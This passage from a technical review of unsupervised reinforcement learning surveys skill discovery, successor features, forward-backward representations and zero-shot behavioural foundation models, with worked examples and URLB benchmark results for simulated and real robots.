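The first term rewards the agent when the change in φ matches the code it was following. The second penalises changes that would also match other codes. This is a form of contrastive learning that pairs steps with codes instead of images with images.

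METRA trains φ on something close to both terms but rewards the policy only for the first. Including the second term would reduce the benefit of moving further. For example, with a two-dimensional code of length 1 and a step in exactly the right direction, increasing the change in φ from 1 to 3 raises the reward from 1 to 3 under the first term alone, but only from 0.76 to 1.4 under both.

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ directly on the lower bound and gives the policy the same reward as METRA. To evaluate an action, CSF predicts a vector called the successor features, which is the total discounted change in φ that will follow. The dot product of this vector and the code gives the expected return.

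The main ingredients were tested on the ant. Replacing METRA's training of φ with the contrastive version did not change METRA's coverage. Adding the second term back into CSF's reward stopped CSF from discovering skills. Three other ways of scoring the match between steps and codes also failed badly.

With ten runs on each of six tasks, CSF did roughly as well as METRA, and both generally outperformed the other methods. Each did better than the other on some tasks. For example, METRA was slightly better at guiding the humanoid to a goal without further training.

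The reply shows that METRA's representation doesn't depend on the Wasserstein theory. But it also confirms the original complaint about mutual information, because the policy learned useful skills only when its reward left out part of the mutual information bound. Zheng and colleagues describe the reward that worked as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

### Outdated labels

METRA learned slowly from its data. For the quadruped and the humanoid, it made only one training update for every 16 environment steps. Its inventors attributed this mainly to the basic learning algorithm they used. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, identified another cause in the way these methods reuse old experience.

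Each stored episode is labelled with the code the agent was following, but the meaning of a code changes as φ and the policy change. Suppose the code "up" once made the robot walk east, but φ has changed and walking east now corresponds to "right". The old episode is still labelled "up", so training on it pushes φ and the policy back towards the old meaning. Reusing the data more often makes this worse.

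The July 2026 paper introduces a method called GenDa, which replaces the old label with the direction in which the episode moves under the current φ:

new z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖

Relabelling could make all the skills identical, because the new labels would still match perfectly if φ sent every episode in the same direction. GenDa therefore adds a penalty when different episodes point in similar directions. It trains the policy on both the original labels and labels taken from shorter stretches of each episode.

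The team found a second fault in METRA's skills. When they moved the ant from the point where it had always started training, the same skill code produced a different path. The policy had learned to depend on the ant's absolute position, which is irrelevant to walking. GenDa gives the policy a compressed version of the state that leaves out what φ already represents, mainly location.

Over four runs per environment, GenDa covered more than the skill-discovery methods METRA, CSF, DIAYN and CIC in every environment tested. It also learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, which the other methods failed to do.

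### Skills that memorise the maze

*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) found a similar weakness in HILP, which learns skills from a fixed dataset. Like METRA, HILP rewards movement in a chosen direction through a space where distances represent travel time. Its skills cover the training maze well but fail in mazes with a different layout. Travel times depend on where the walls are, so HILP may learn skills that follow the corridors of the training maze. A robot that could move in each of the four compass directions could navigate any of the mazes.

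Their remedy, published in October 2026, relies on bisimulation, which groups situations by how they respond to actions. It has three parts:

1. Learn which combinations of state and goal call for similar actions, such as going two cells east in different corridors.
2. Build φ from these similarities, so that the same action tends to change φ in the same direction throughout the maze.
3. Show the skill policy only the features that determine how a state responds to actions, and hide the rest of the layout.

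Abbasfar and colleagues trained the skills on low-quality data from a single maze and then used them in new ones, with either a planner or a controller that learned to combine them. The skills transferred, and the system did better than existing methods that learn to reach goals from recorded data. The tradeoff is that φ no longer measures travel time accurately over long distances. The method also starts from existing data, so the results don't show whether an agent could gather suitable data for itself.

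Both 2026 methods make skills more reusable by hiding information about where the agent is. A skill for walking left would then work the same way whether it led to a hub or to a trap. Any preference for keeping options open would have to come from the controller or planner that chooses the skill.

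## Why diverse skills do not cover every possible task

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) showed in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that when skills are learned by maximising mutual information, picking the one that earns the most reward does not, in general, solve every later task, however many skill codes the designer provides. They also proved that, under strong assumptions about how the agent learns, the average of these skills is the best starting point for learning an unknown task.

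Both results assume that the agent maximises mutual information perfectly, in an environment with a finite number of states S and actions A. DIAYN only approximates this objective.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A policy's state occupancy is a list of S numbers that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point. With three states, all such lists form a triangle. A point at a corner means the agent spends all its time in one state, and a point at the centre means it divides its time evenly. The dynamics usually rule out part of the triangle. For example, an agent that has to pass through one state to reach another can't spend all its time in the second.

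The achievable points have no gaps between them. Suppose two policies have occupancies ρ₁ and ρ₂. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them has an occupancy halfway between the two. A single policy can do the same without the coin, by mixing the two policies' action probabilities in each state according to how much time each policy spends there:

π(a | s) = [λρ₁(s)π₁(a | s) + (1 − λ)ρ₂(s)π₂(a | s)] / [λρ₁(s) + (1 − λ)ρ₂(s)]

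Here λ is the weight on the first policy, which is 1/2 for a fair coin. The achievable occupancies therefore form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Each corner is the occupancy of a policy that never acts randomly, and every other achievable occupancy is a mixture of corners.

If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward per step is Σ ρ(s)r(s). The reward function is also a list of S numbers, so we can draw it as an arrow, and the best policy is the one whose occupancy lies furthest in the arrow's direction. A corner of the polytope is always furthest, though it may tie with the rest of an edge or face, so every reward has an optimal policy at a corner. Each corner is also optimal for some reward. A set of skills with one at each corner would contain an optimal policy for every reward. Eysenbach and colleagues call the search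 for the smallest such set the vertex discovery problem.

In the trap-and-hub world with long episodes, the polytope has five corners, one for each resting place. Waiting at the hub is one of them, and it is optimal only if the reward there is at least as high as at every other place.

### Why skills end up at the furthest corners

The mutual information between skills and states is the average distance, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, from each skill's occupancy ρ_z to the average occupancy ρ̄ of all the skills:

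I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄)

Here p(z) is how often the agent uses skill z. The agent can raise this total by using the more distant skills more often, though this also moves the average. As in the empowerment theorem of Ji and colleagues, every skill still in use at the maximum is equally far from the average, and no achievable occupancy is further away. A skill inside the polytope can't meet this condition, because some corner is always further from the average. Every skill in use is therefore at a corner and is optimal for some reward.

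In an environment with S states, the agent learns at most S distinct skills, and any extra codes produce duplicates. The average occupancy has S − 1 unknowns, because its entries must sum to one, and the shared distance is one more. Each distinct skill in use adds an equation, because its distance from the average must equal the shared distance. More than S equations in S unknowns normally have no solution. The bound therefore needs a regularity condition, that no more than S corners lie at the same distance from a common centre.

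The polytope can have as many as A^S corners. With ten states and four actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most ten skills. Many environments have far fewer corners, though, and in the trap-and-hub world five skills are enough to cover them all.

The bound hardly matters for a robot with continuous states, because S is infinite and the designer may supply only 16 codes. The more general problem is that maximizing mutual information tends to select corners far from the average, and a task may need a corner closer to it.

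### A missing skill in a three-state world

Eysenbach and colleagues plotted the skills for several small environments with random dynamics. In one with three states, the agent learned only two skills because a third would have reduced the average distance. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with numbers. The agent has three actions, each with fixed probabilities of leading to each state, regardless of the current state. The table shows the three corners of the polytope, ignoring the starting state. Distances are in nats from the average of the first two corners.

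| Action the agent always takes | Time in state 1 | Time in state 2 | Time in state 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.253 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.253 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 |

If the agent uses the first two skills equally often, the mutual information is 0.253 nats. Using the third skill a tenth of the time lowers it to 0.237, so the set with the highest mutual information excludes that skill.

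Suppose a later task gives a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. Always taking the third action would average 0.4 per step, but each learned skill averages 0.2. A controller that switches between the two skills also averages 0.2, since neither skill ever takes the third action. In other environments, switching can produce behaviour that no single skill has, so it can sometimes reach a missing corner.

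Two simple changes to the objective don't solve the problem. The first makes skills distinguishable by their actions as well as their states. This raises the limit to S × A skills, but the additional skills may differ only in their actions. In an example with three states and four actions, this version and the original each covered three of the six corners. The second change trains a separate policy for each combination of state and action, rewarding it only for that combination. Eysenbach and colleagues found a three-state world in which none of these policies was optimal for a task that gave equal reward in two of the states. Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm uses similar rewards, but only to collect data.

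### The best starting point for an unknown task

The positive result concerns an agent that can change its behaviour after it learns the reward. The agent starts with an occupancy ρ, an opponent chooses a reward r, and the agent moves to a new occupancy ρ*. Its cost is

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [max over ρ⁺ of Σ ρ⁺(s)r(s) − Σ ρ*(s)r(s) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)]

The difference between the two sums is the agent's regret, the reward it misses by not behaving optimally. The last term charges it for moving away from its starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that

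min over ρ of max over r of cost(ρ, r) = max over p(z) of I(S; Z)

and that the best starting point is the average occupancy of the mutual-information skills. To produce this occupancy, the agent draws a code at random for each episode, using each skill as often as the optimal mixture requires, and follows that skill.

The agent can always move to the optimal occupancy ρ⁺, where it has no regret and its total loss is D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The opponent can rule out a lower loss by choosing the reward r(s) = log [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)], with a very large penalty wherever ρ⁺(s) is zero. Under this reward, stopping at any other occupancy ρ* adds at least D(ρ* ‖ ρ⁺) to the loss. The worst-case loss is therefore the distance from ρ to the furthest achievable occupancy. The starting point that minimises this distance is the centre of the polytope in the sense that Ji and colleagues later used for empowerment, and the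 minimum distance equals the maximum mutual information.

The problem is like placing a depot so that the longest delivery trip is as short as possible. Only the most distant customers affect the location. In the three-state example, the depot is the average occupancy (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the two learned skills are the distant customers, each 0.253 nats away. The missing corner is only 0.105 nats away, so the objective can leave out a skill that some task needs and still provide the best starting point for the worst case.

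### What the guarantee assumes

In the trap-and-hub world with long episodes, the best starting point gives each of the five resting places a fifth of the agent's time. If the task then gives a reward of 1 per step in room A, the response with the lowest total penalty raises the time spent in A from 20% to about 40%. That penalty is about 0.7, most of which is regret. If the reward is 10, the agent spends almost all its time in A and the penalty is 1.61 nats, or 2.3 bits, which is practically the maximum. Because the opponent can choose rewards of any size, the theorem describes tasks where the reward is large enough to justify a complete change of behaviour.

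Like the maximum-entropy mixture, this starting point doesn't ensure that the policy is easy to adapt to a later task. A policy that always waits at the hub would be a terrible starting point by this measure, because it never visits room A and its distance to the optimal occupancy is therefore infinite. Yet the agent would only have to change its action at the hub to behave optimally. Distance between occupancies can therefore be a poor guide to how much a policy has to change.

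Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised. It corresponds to applying one step of a natural gradient method directly to the occupancy. Such a method takes account of the distance between distributions when it makes an update. A real learning program adjusts the parameters of a policy instead. Making the idealised update this way would require knowing how each adjustment affects the states the agent visits, and finding this out would probably require more exploration. The theorem does not account for the work of collecting that data and estimating occupancies from it. It also assumes that each skill can have its own parameters. When all the skills share one neural network, the network may not be able to produce some of the occupancies in the polytope.

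The best starting point also depends on whether we judge it by the worst case or the average. If later tasks needed each of the three corners in the three-state example equally often, the starting point with the lowest average distance would be the average of all three. Moving there would reduce the average distance from 0.204 to 0.191 nats but increase the longest from 0.253 to 0.265. The difference is small here, but it could be large if most tasks needed similar behaviour and one needed something very different. Meta-learning, which uses a collection of training tasks to find a starting point that adapts quickly, usually aims for good average performance.

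### Starting from one skill

Most practical methods don't start from the average. They choose one of the learned skills and train it further. Yang and colleagues analyse this procedure and define its worst-case cost as

max over r of min over z of D(ρ_z ‖ ρ_r)

where ρ_r is the optimal occupancy for reward r. In the three-state example, the missing corner is 0.34 nats from the nearest learned skill, more than three times its distance from the average. A guarantee about the average therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that starts from a single skill.

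Yang and colleagues also drop the regularity condition. Several sets of skills can then tie for the highest mutual information, and some of these sets contain two nearly identical skills. Sampling skills equally often, as DIAYN does, doesn't prevent this. In one example, four corners are equally far from the centre, but four equally frequent skills reach the maximum mutual information only if two share one corner and two share another.

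To choose between tied sets, the paper proposes a measure called LSEPIN:

LSEPIN = min over z of I(S; 1_z)

Here 1_z records whether the agent is following skill z, so the measure is low if even one skill is hard to tell apart from the rest. When tied sets share a skill, a higher score for that skill gives a lower upper bound on the adaptation cost for tasks furthest from it. Extending this result to all tasks requires further assumptions, including that there are many states and that optimal occupancies are far from the average.

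LSEPIN has little experimental support. On a task where a simulated ant had to reach given positions, LSEPIN's correlation with reward was 0.95, compared with 0.92 for mutual information. When the researchers calculated both measures from the ant's position alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.83. But they compared only three agents, one of them untrained, which is too few to show that either measure predicts performance better.

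### Finding every corner

Yang and colleagues also try replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which METRA uses to reward skills for ending up far apart. Their objective adds up the distances between all pairs of skills, counting each pair twice. If any two different states are a distance of 1 apart, three skills at the three corners of the earlier example score 2.8, while two copies of the first skill and one of the second score 2.4. The objective therefore favours learning the skill that mutual information leaves out, although it can still produce duplicates in other environments.

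Another method, PWSEP, learns one skill at a time and places each as far as possible from every mixture of the earlier ones. No corner is a mixture of other points in the polytope, so an undiscovered corner always lies some distance from those mixtures. With perfect optimisation, PWSEP finds every corner, one per round, which could still take a million rounds in an environment with ten states. Optimisation is less reliable in practice. In a maze test, the last skill moved away from the others and left a branch of the maze unexplored.

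In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) had already solved the vertex discovery problem in principle by training on task rewards. Their algorithm, SFOLS, repeatedly chooses a new reward and learns a policy for it, until its set of policies contains an optimal one for every weighted sum of the given reward features. With one feature per state, this covers every reward that depends only on the state. However, the number of candidate rewards grows exponentially with the number of features. Yang and colleagues add that SFOLS may learn more policies than there are vertices, because it can also include policies on the edges and faces.

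An agent may not need a separate policy for every corner if it can combine a few policies in different ways in different states. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) looks for a small set of policies that an agent can combine into an optimal policy for any task in a given family.

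## Choosing a ready-made policy when the reward arrives

After skill discovery, an agent still has to find out which of its skills suits a new task, and it may not have learned a suitable one. Other methods try to prepare a good policy for every reward in advance. When the reward arrives, a short calculation selects a policy, and the agent needs no further training or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning and often call the trained systems behavioural foundation models.

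### Successor features

The calculation builds on a way of separating what a policy does from what its results are worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that makes and sells several goods whose prices keep changing. Let the features φ be the quantity of each good it makes at a given step, and let the weights w be the prices. The reward is then

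r = φᵀw

The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted totals it will produce if it starts in state s with action a:

ψ(s, a) = average of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

The value of the action is ψ(s, a)ᵀw. Suppose one policy makes a discounted total of 10 chairs and 2 tables, and another makes 3 chairs and 6 tables. If chairs sell for 5 and tables for 10, the policies are worth 70 and 75. If the price of a chair rises to 10, they are worth 120 and 90, and the agent should switch to the first. It can work this out without making more furniture. An agent can learn ψ with any standard method for learning values, by treating each feature as a reward.

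An agent with several stored policies can also combine them. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state.

The combined policy can also be better than every skill it draws on. In the three-state world where maximizing mutual information failed to produce a useful skill, each learned skill earned only 0.2 per step on one task. Successor features also let the agent evaluate taking any action once and then following a skill. The third action, which neither skill uses, has the best chance of leading to the reward, so the combined policy takes it every time and earns 0.4 per step. The agent still needs data about that action to evaluate it.

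This approach handles only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, so somebody has to choose good features. It also needs a separate set of successor features for each stored policy.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, showed how to learn the features together with a continuous family of policies. A list of d numbers, z, selects a policy from the family and also describes the task that policy is for. The method trains two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and z, and summarises where the policy for z will go next. The backward network B takes a state and summarises how an agent can come to reach it. Training adjusts both so that

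discounted time spent in s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. The left-hand side is the state occupancy of the policy for z after it starts in s with action a, without the factor 1 − γ.

Training uses no reward. The program picks z at random, takes a recorded step from s to a next state, and compares the predictions from these two states of how much time the agent will spend in an unrelated state s′. The prediction from s should equal the time the agent spends in s′ immediately, plus γ times the prediction from the next state.

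In each state, the policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. When a reward r arrives, the task vector is

z = average over the data of r(s′)B(s′)

To see why this works, multiply the discounted time in each state by the reward there and add up the results:

value of a = Σ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)r(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz

The policy for z already chooses the action that maximises the right-hand side. It therefore takes the best action according to its own values in every state, which makes it optimal. If the task is to reach one particular state, the task vector is B of that state.

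With perfect training, this gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward. But perfect training requires d to be at least the number of combinations of state and action, which is infinite for a robot with continuous states. With a smaller d, the method loses some information about the reward and treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, which included mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm, the agents kept their long-range behaviour but blurred rewards that were close together.

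The method also "does not solve exploration", in the paper's words. Its training data has to cover the states a later reward might depend on, as with the guarantees for reward-free exploration. Touati and Ollivier explored by following policies for random values of z, while many later studies use data collected by a novelty-seeking agent such as RND.

### A regression by hand

Averaging r(s′)B(s′) is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the reward on a rescaled version of B. Many related methods run the regression directly. They look for the z that makes the predicted reward φᵀz as close as possible to the true one:

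z = (Σφφᵀ)⁻¹ Σφr

Suppose an agent in the trap-and-hub world has learned just two features.

| Place | Features φ |
|---|---|
| Start, trap, hub | (0, 0) |
| Room A | (1, 0) |
| Room B | (0, 1) |
| Room C | (1, 1) |

With one sample from each place, the formula reduces to two equations:

2z₁ + z₂ = reward in A + reward in C

z₁ + 2z₂ = reward in B + reward in C

If room A gives a reward of 1 and the other rooms give 0, the right-hand sides are 1 and 0, so z = (2/3, −1/3). The predicted rewards are 2/3 in A, −1/3 in B and 1/3 in C. All three are wrong, but the prediction for A is still the highest, so the agent goes to A and earns the maximum reward.

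If A and B both give a reward of 1 and C gives nothing, both right-hand sides are 1, so z = (1/3, 1/3). The prediction for C is then 2/3, twice as high as for A or B, and the agent goes to C even though it gives no reward. A reward in C alone would produce the same task vector, so no policy could respond correctly to both tasks.

If the reward is at the hub, z = (0, 0) and every action looks equally good, so the agent may even go left into the trap. A separate feature for each resting place would prevent all these mistakes.

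### A humanoid robot

The most ambitious physical test so far is *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which controls a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 29 joints. The researchers trained forward-backward representations in simulation, using thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. During training, they pushed the simulated robot and varied physical properties such as friction and the weight of its parts, so that the policy would also work on the real robot.

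The repertoire comes from both reward-free exploration and human motion data. The team used LAFAN1, a collection of 40 human motion recordings, each several minutes long, which they adapted to the robot's body. A discriminator learned to tell the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy earned a reward for movements that looked human. This reward affected how the robot moved and which movements it tried during training. Penalties discouraged unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

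A user can give the finished system a task as a reward function, a target pose or a movement to copy. The system turns a reward function into a task vector with the usual average, and turns a pose into one by applying B to it. For a movement, it sums B over the next few frames and updates the vector as the movement goes on.

The table compares BFM-Zero with an idealised version that had complete information about the robot's state and was trained and run under fixed physics. Returns are totals over 500 steps. Errors measure how far the joints were from their targets, so lower errors are better.

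| Simulated test | Error when copying movements | Return on reward tasks | Error when reaching poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised version | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| BFM-Zero, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| BFM-Zero, different simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |

Making the system suitable for a real robot reduced performance by only 2% on copying movements but by 26% on reward tasks. Li and colleagues attribute part of this larger drop to sparse rewards, with which small mistakes lower the score more. They also suspect the regression, which calculates each task vector from a random sample of stored states, so the same reward can produce different policies. For one of the two rewards they examined closely, a few samples led to very poor behaviour.

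Using a single model, the real robot copied walks, dances and sports movements, moved between poses, and followed simple rewards for speed or arm height. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. It also stayed standing when kicked, and got up after someone dragged it to the ground. These tests were qualitative and covered selected tasks.

The team could also search for a better task vector without retraining the networks. While standing on one leg with an extra 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. With the vector found by the search, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search reduced the tracking error by about 29% for a leap over a surface with altered friction. But what the robot can do still depends on the human movements in its training data.

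### Features that fail to separate states

Later work has found weaknesses at several stages, beginning with the representation. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that when d is too small, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. They also found that training may not converge to a correct solution, because F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. In a world with a starting state and two states the agent could never leave, the method still made errors after 100,000 updates.

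Their simpler version learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each task. It converged in the small world and scored higher than the original in 8 of 10 larger test domains, though several gains were small. On a simulated four-legged robot, the average score rose from 246 to 645. But one round of improvement may not be enough if the best policy is very different from the one that collected the data.

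In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (March 2026), Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues tried learning the features by predicting the features of the next states. On its own, this made the features of different states increasingly alike. If rooms A and B have nearly the same features, no reasonable task vector can give one a much higher reward than the other. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the features spread out in different directions.

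With this penalty, the simple method was competitive with forward-backward representations and other elaborate methods. It scored higher than forward-backward representations when a four-legged robot had to jump (733 against 567), but lower when a two-legged walker had to flip (493 against 977). Its advantage was clearest on data that covered few behaviours, where it beat every other method tested on five of six tasks. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to the other methods learning features by evaluating policies whose actions may be missing from the data.

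### Picking the wrong policy

The regression may not find a good policy even when the network holds one. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, October 2026) showed how common states can outweigh rare ones that matter more. We can adapt the worked example to show this. Suppose room A gives a reward of 3, B gives 1 and C gives nothing.

| Samples from A, B and C | Task vector | Predicted rewards in A, B and C | Where the agent goes |
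|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (5/3, −1/3) | 1.67, −0.33, 1.33 | A |
| 1, 10, 10 | (−1/3, 2/3) | −0.33, 0.67, 0.33 | B |

The rewards are the same in both rows. With more samples from B and C, the regression fits those rooms better but has a large error in A, the best room.

Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. The adjustment takes about a second and doesn't change the networks. On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward representations, and from 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA, another representation. On tasks with frequent rewards, it improved results on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks.

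Adding features doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one maze, with the same number of reward samples, least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500. BLS succeeded 79.6% of the time with 500 features.

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, also search for a better task vector, but favour policies that stay in states that the data covers. When Tu and colleagues tested this method on their nine tasks, it averaged 40.2%, about the same as least squares, though success on one manipulation task rose from 7.6% to 33.5%. In both studies, agents improved without learning new behaviour because the network already contained a better policy.

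### Finding out the reward by acting

All these calculations need a set of states with known rewards. If the reward is a user's reaction, for example, the agent may have to act before it has any. In June 2026, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, proposed using the ready-made policies to explore. At each step, the agent chooses the z that maximises

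ψ(s, z)ᵀẑ + √β × √(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z))

Here ẑ is its current estimate of the task vector, β controls how much it explores, and V records which features it has already encountered. The first term is the expected return. The second resembles the uncertainty bonus used in linear worlds, but it covers everything the policy is expected to visit, not just the next action.

In a 9-by-9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent found the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. It explored only as far as its features could distinguish places. When each feature marked a block of cells, for instance, the agent had no incentive to visit the far corners of a block it had already entered.

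The agent could leave every place in the grid, but it can't leave the trap in the trap-and-hub world. In that world, with one feature per resting place and γ at 0.9, the exploration term at the start is proportional to 10 for going to the trap, 10 for waiting at the hub and 9.1 for entering a room. The agent is therefore as willing to try the trap first as the hub, although it could never test the rooms from the trap. The formula measures what the agent would learn if it kept following one policy, and leaves out the benefit of being able to change policy later.

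### New environments

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) that behavioural foundation models trained in several environments at once performed badly because their policies averaged over the different dynamics. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can work out new ones from experience, handles differing dynamics better but depends on the rewards used in training.

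The hybrid MetaBFM estimates the current dynamics from recent experience and has adjustable settings for following task rewards, using a task vector, or exploring. The exploration setting relies on an explicit intrinsic reward, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on task reward would learn to explore.

Grigsby and colleagues trained it on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker, with walking forwards as the only task reward. On new bodies, the reward-following setting was better at walking forwards, but it failed to adapt to rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. The task-vector setting kept improving on these over many episodes. After training on 45 robot-arm tasks, the method failed on all five held-out manipulation tasks with either setting, although the task-vector setting could adapt to a simple new reward for reaching a target.

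### Competence without open options

When these systems work, one network holds good policies for many rewards and switches between them as soon as it receives a new task vector. It doesn't need to keep its options open to do this. For example, the robot in BFM-Zero got up after a fall because its task was to hold a standing pose, which it couldn't do while lying on the floor.

A full repertoire may not even include a policy for exploring. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a world with one state and two actions. Whatever the reward, always taking one of the actions is optimal, so a forward-backward representation can meet all its requirements with policies that never mix the two. The repertoire may therefore lack a policy that tries both actions equally often. The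 paper's version adds a bonus for random behaviour during training so that the repertoire includes such policies, but a user still has to ask for one.

In the trap-and-hub world, waiting at the hub would be just one of the policies in a perfect representation, and the agent would follow it only if the task vector corresponded to it.

Uncertainty about the task wouldn't change this by itself. Suppose the designers don't know which place is rewarded and give the agent the average reward, 0.2 in every resting place. Going left and going right then have the same value. Choosing a policy for one fixed reward leaves out the chance to learn more at the hub and change plan.

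## Benchmark evidence on whether pretraining speeds up learning

Most pretrained agents have no ready-made policy for every reward, so they must train further on a new task before they can act well. Researchers therefore measure how much faster they learn than agents that start from nothing. On the field's standard benchmark, the best pretrained agents scored roughly half as high as fully trained agents in 2021 and about as high by 2023. The cause of this rise matters because an agent can learn faster for many reasons unrelated to keeping its options open.

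### Three bodies and twelve tasks

The benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, known as URLB, has three simulated bodies with four tasks each.

| Body | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Walker, with two legs, moving in a vertical plane | Stand, walk, flip, run |
| Quadruped, moving in three dimensions | Stand, walk, jump, run |
| Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper | Reach top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right |

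The team tested eight pretraining methods from three families: prediction-based rewards (ICM, RND and disagreement), state-coverage rewards (APT and Proto-RL) and skill discovery (DIAYN, SMM and APS). Earlier papers had paired such rewards with different learning algorithms, which made their results hard to compare. In URLB, all eight methods use the same algorithm and differ only in the intrinsic reward.

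The program saved copies of each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million pretraining steps, and each copy then had 100,000 steps with the task reward. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds, using either state coordinates, such as joint positions, or camera images as input. The score compares the result with a reference agent that trained on the one task for 2 million steps:

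score = 100% × (return after pretraining and 100,000 task steps) / (return of the reference agent)

For instance, the reference walker earned 971 for walking when it learned from images. An agent without pretraining earned 141 (15% of that) after 100,000 steps, and one pretrained on disagreement earned 424 (44%). On the quadruped's jumping task, however, the same kind of pretraining lowered the score from 31% of the reference to 22%.

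Pretraining an agent and adapting it to a single task takes 2.1 million steps in total, slightly more than training the reference agent takes. Pretraining once and adapting to all four tasks on one body takes 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for training four reference agents.

### What the first results showed

None of the eight methods came close to solving the benchmark in 2021, and the best reached 40–70%. With state coordinates as input, an agent with random starting weights was competitive with most of the pretrained ones. It was less competitive with images, which suggests that pretraining helped partly by teaching the network to extract useful features from them. But most pretrained agents also lost 20–50% of their performance when they learned from images.

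Laskin and colleagues tested the effect of longer pretraining for 18 combinations of method family, body and type of input. In nine of them, performance stayed level or fell as pretraining went on. For RND with state coordinates, the effect on returns depended considerably on the body.

| Task | No pretraining | 100,000 steps of RND | 2 million steps of RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | 748 | 857 | 828 |
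| Quadruped: walk | 229 | 229 | 826 |
| Arm: reach bottom right | 117 | 161 | 100 |

Two million steps of RND more than tripled the quadruped's return but left the arm no better off than if it had never pretrained.

Skill methods performed worse than the other two families. On one reaching task, 2 million steps of DIAYN cut the arm's return from 116 to 11. The one early exception was APS, which had the highest average return on all four quadruped tasks after 100,000 steps of pretraining.

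Laskin and colleagues suspected that the skill methods had too few codes, such as the 16 in DIAYN, for the variety of possible behaviour. Researchers had previously tested such methods mostly in environments where an episode ends when the robot falls over. That rule provides information about the later task because it favours staying upright. URLB episodes have a fixed length, so a fallen robot keeps collecting intrinsic reward, and the skills that are easiest to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground.

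### Habits that miss the target

Longer pretraining can make a robot arm worse at reaching a target. In *EUCLID*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2022) compared three policies pretrained for 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million steps, each of which kept the arm in a different region. Only the 500,000-step policy helped with the later task, because it happened to keep the arm near the target. New behaviour had displaced the old as training continued, much as it did in the room-and-corridor worlds that Pratticò and colleagues studied.

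Yuan and colleagues call this the mismatch issue. They address it by learning a model of the dynamics alongside the policy. The model has several output branches, called heads, each of which learns from its own exploration policy and specialises in a different region. When a task arrives, the program tries each head on the task and plans with the best one.

With state coordinates, this system averaged 104% on URLB after 100,000 task steps. Scores can exceed 100% because the reference agents are imperfect. Excluding pretraining steps, the system needed a twentieth of the data the reference agents used.

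### Adding a world model

Learning from images took a little longer to solve. In 2023, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues reported an average score of 93.59% in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*. Their agent compresses each image into a short internal description and learns a world model that predicts how each action will change this description. It can then practise on these predictions without acting in the environment.

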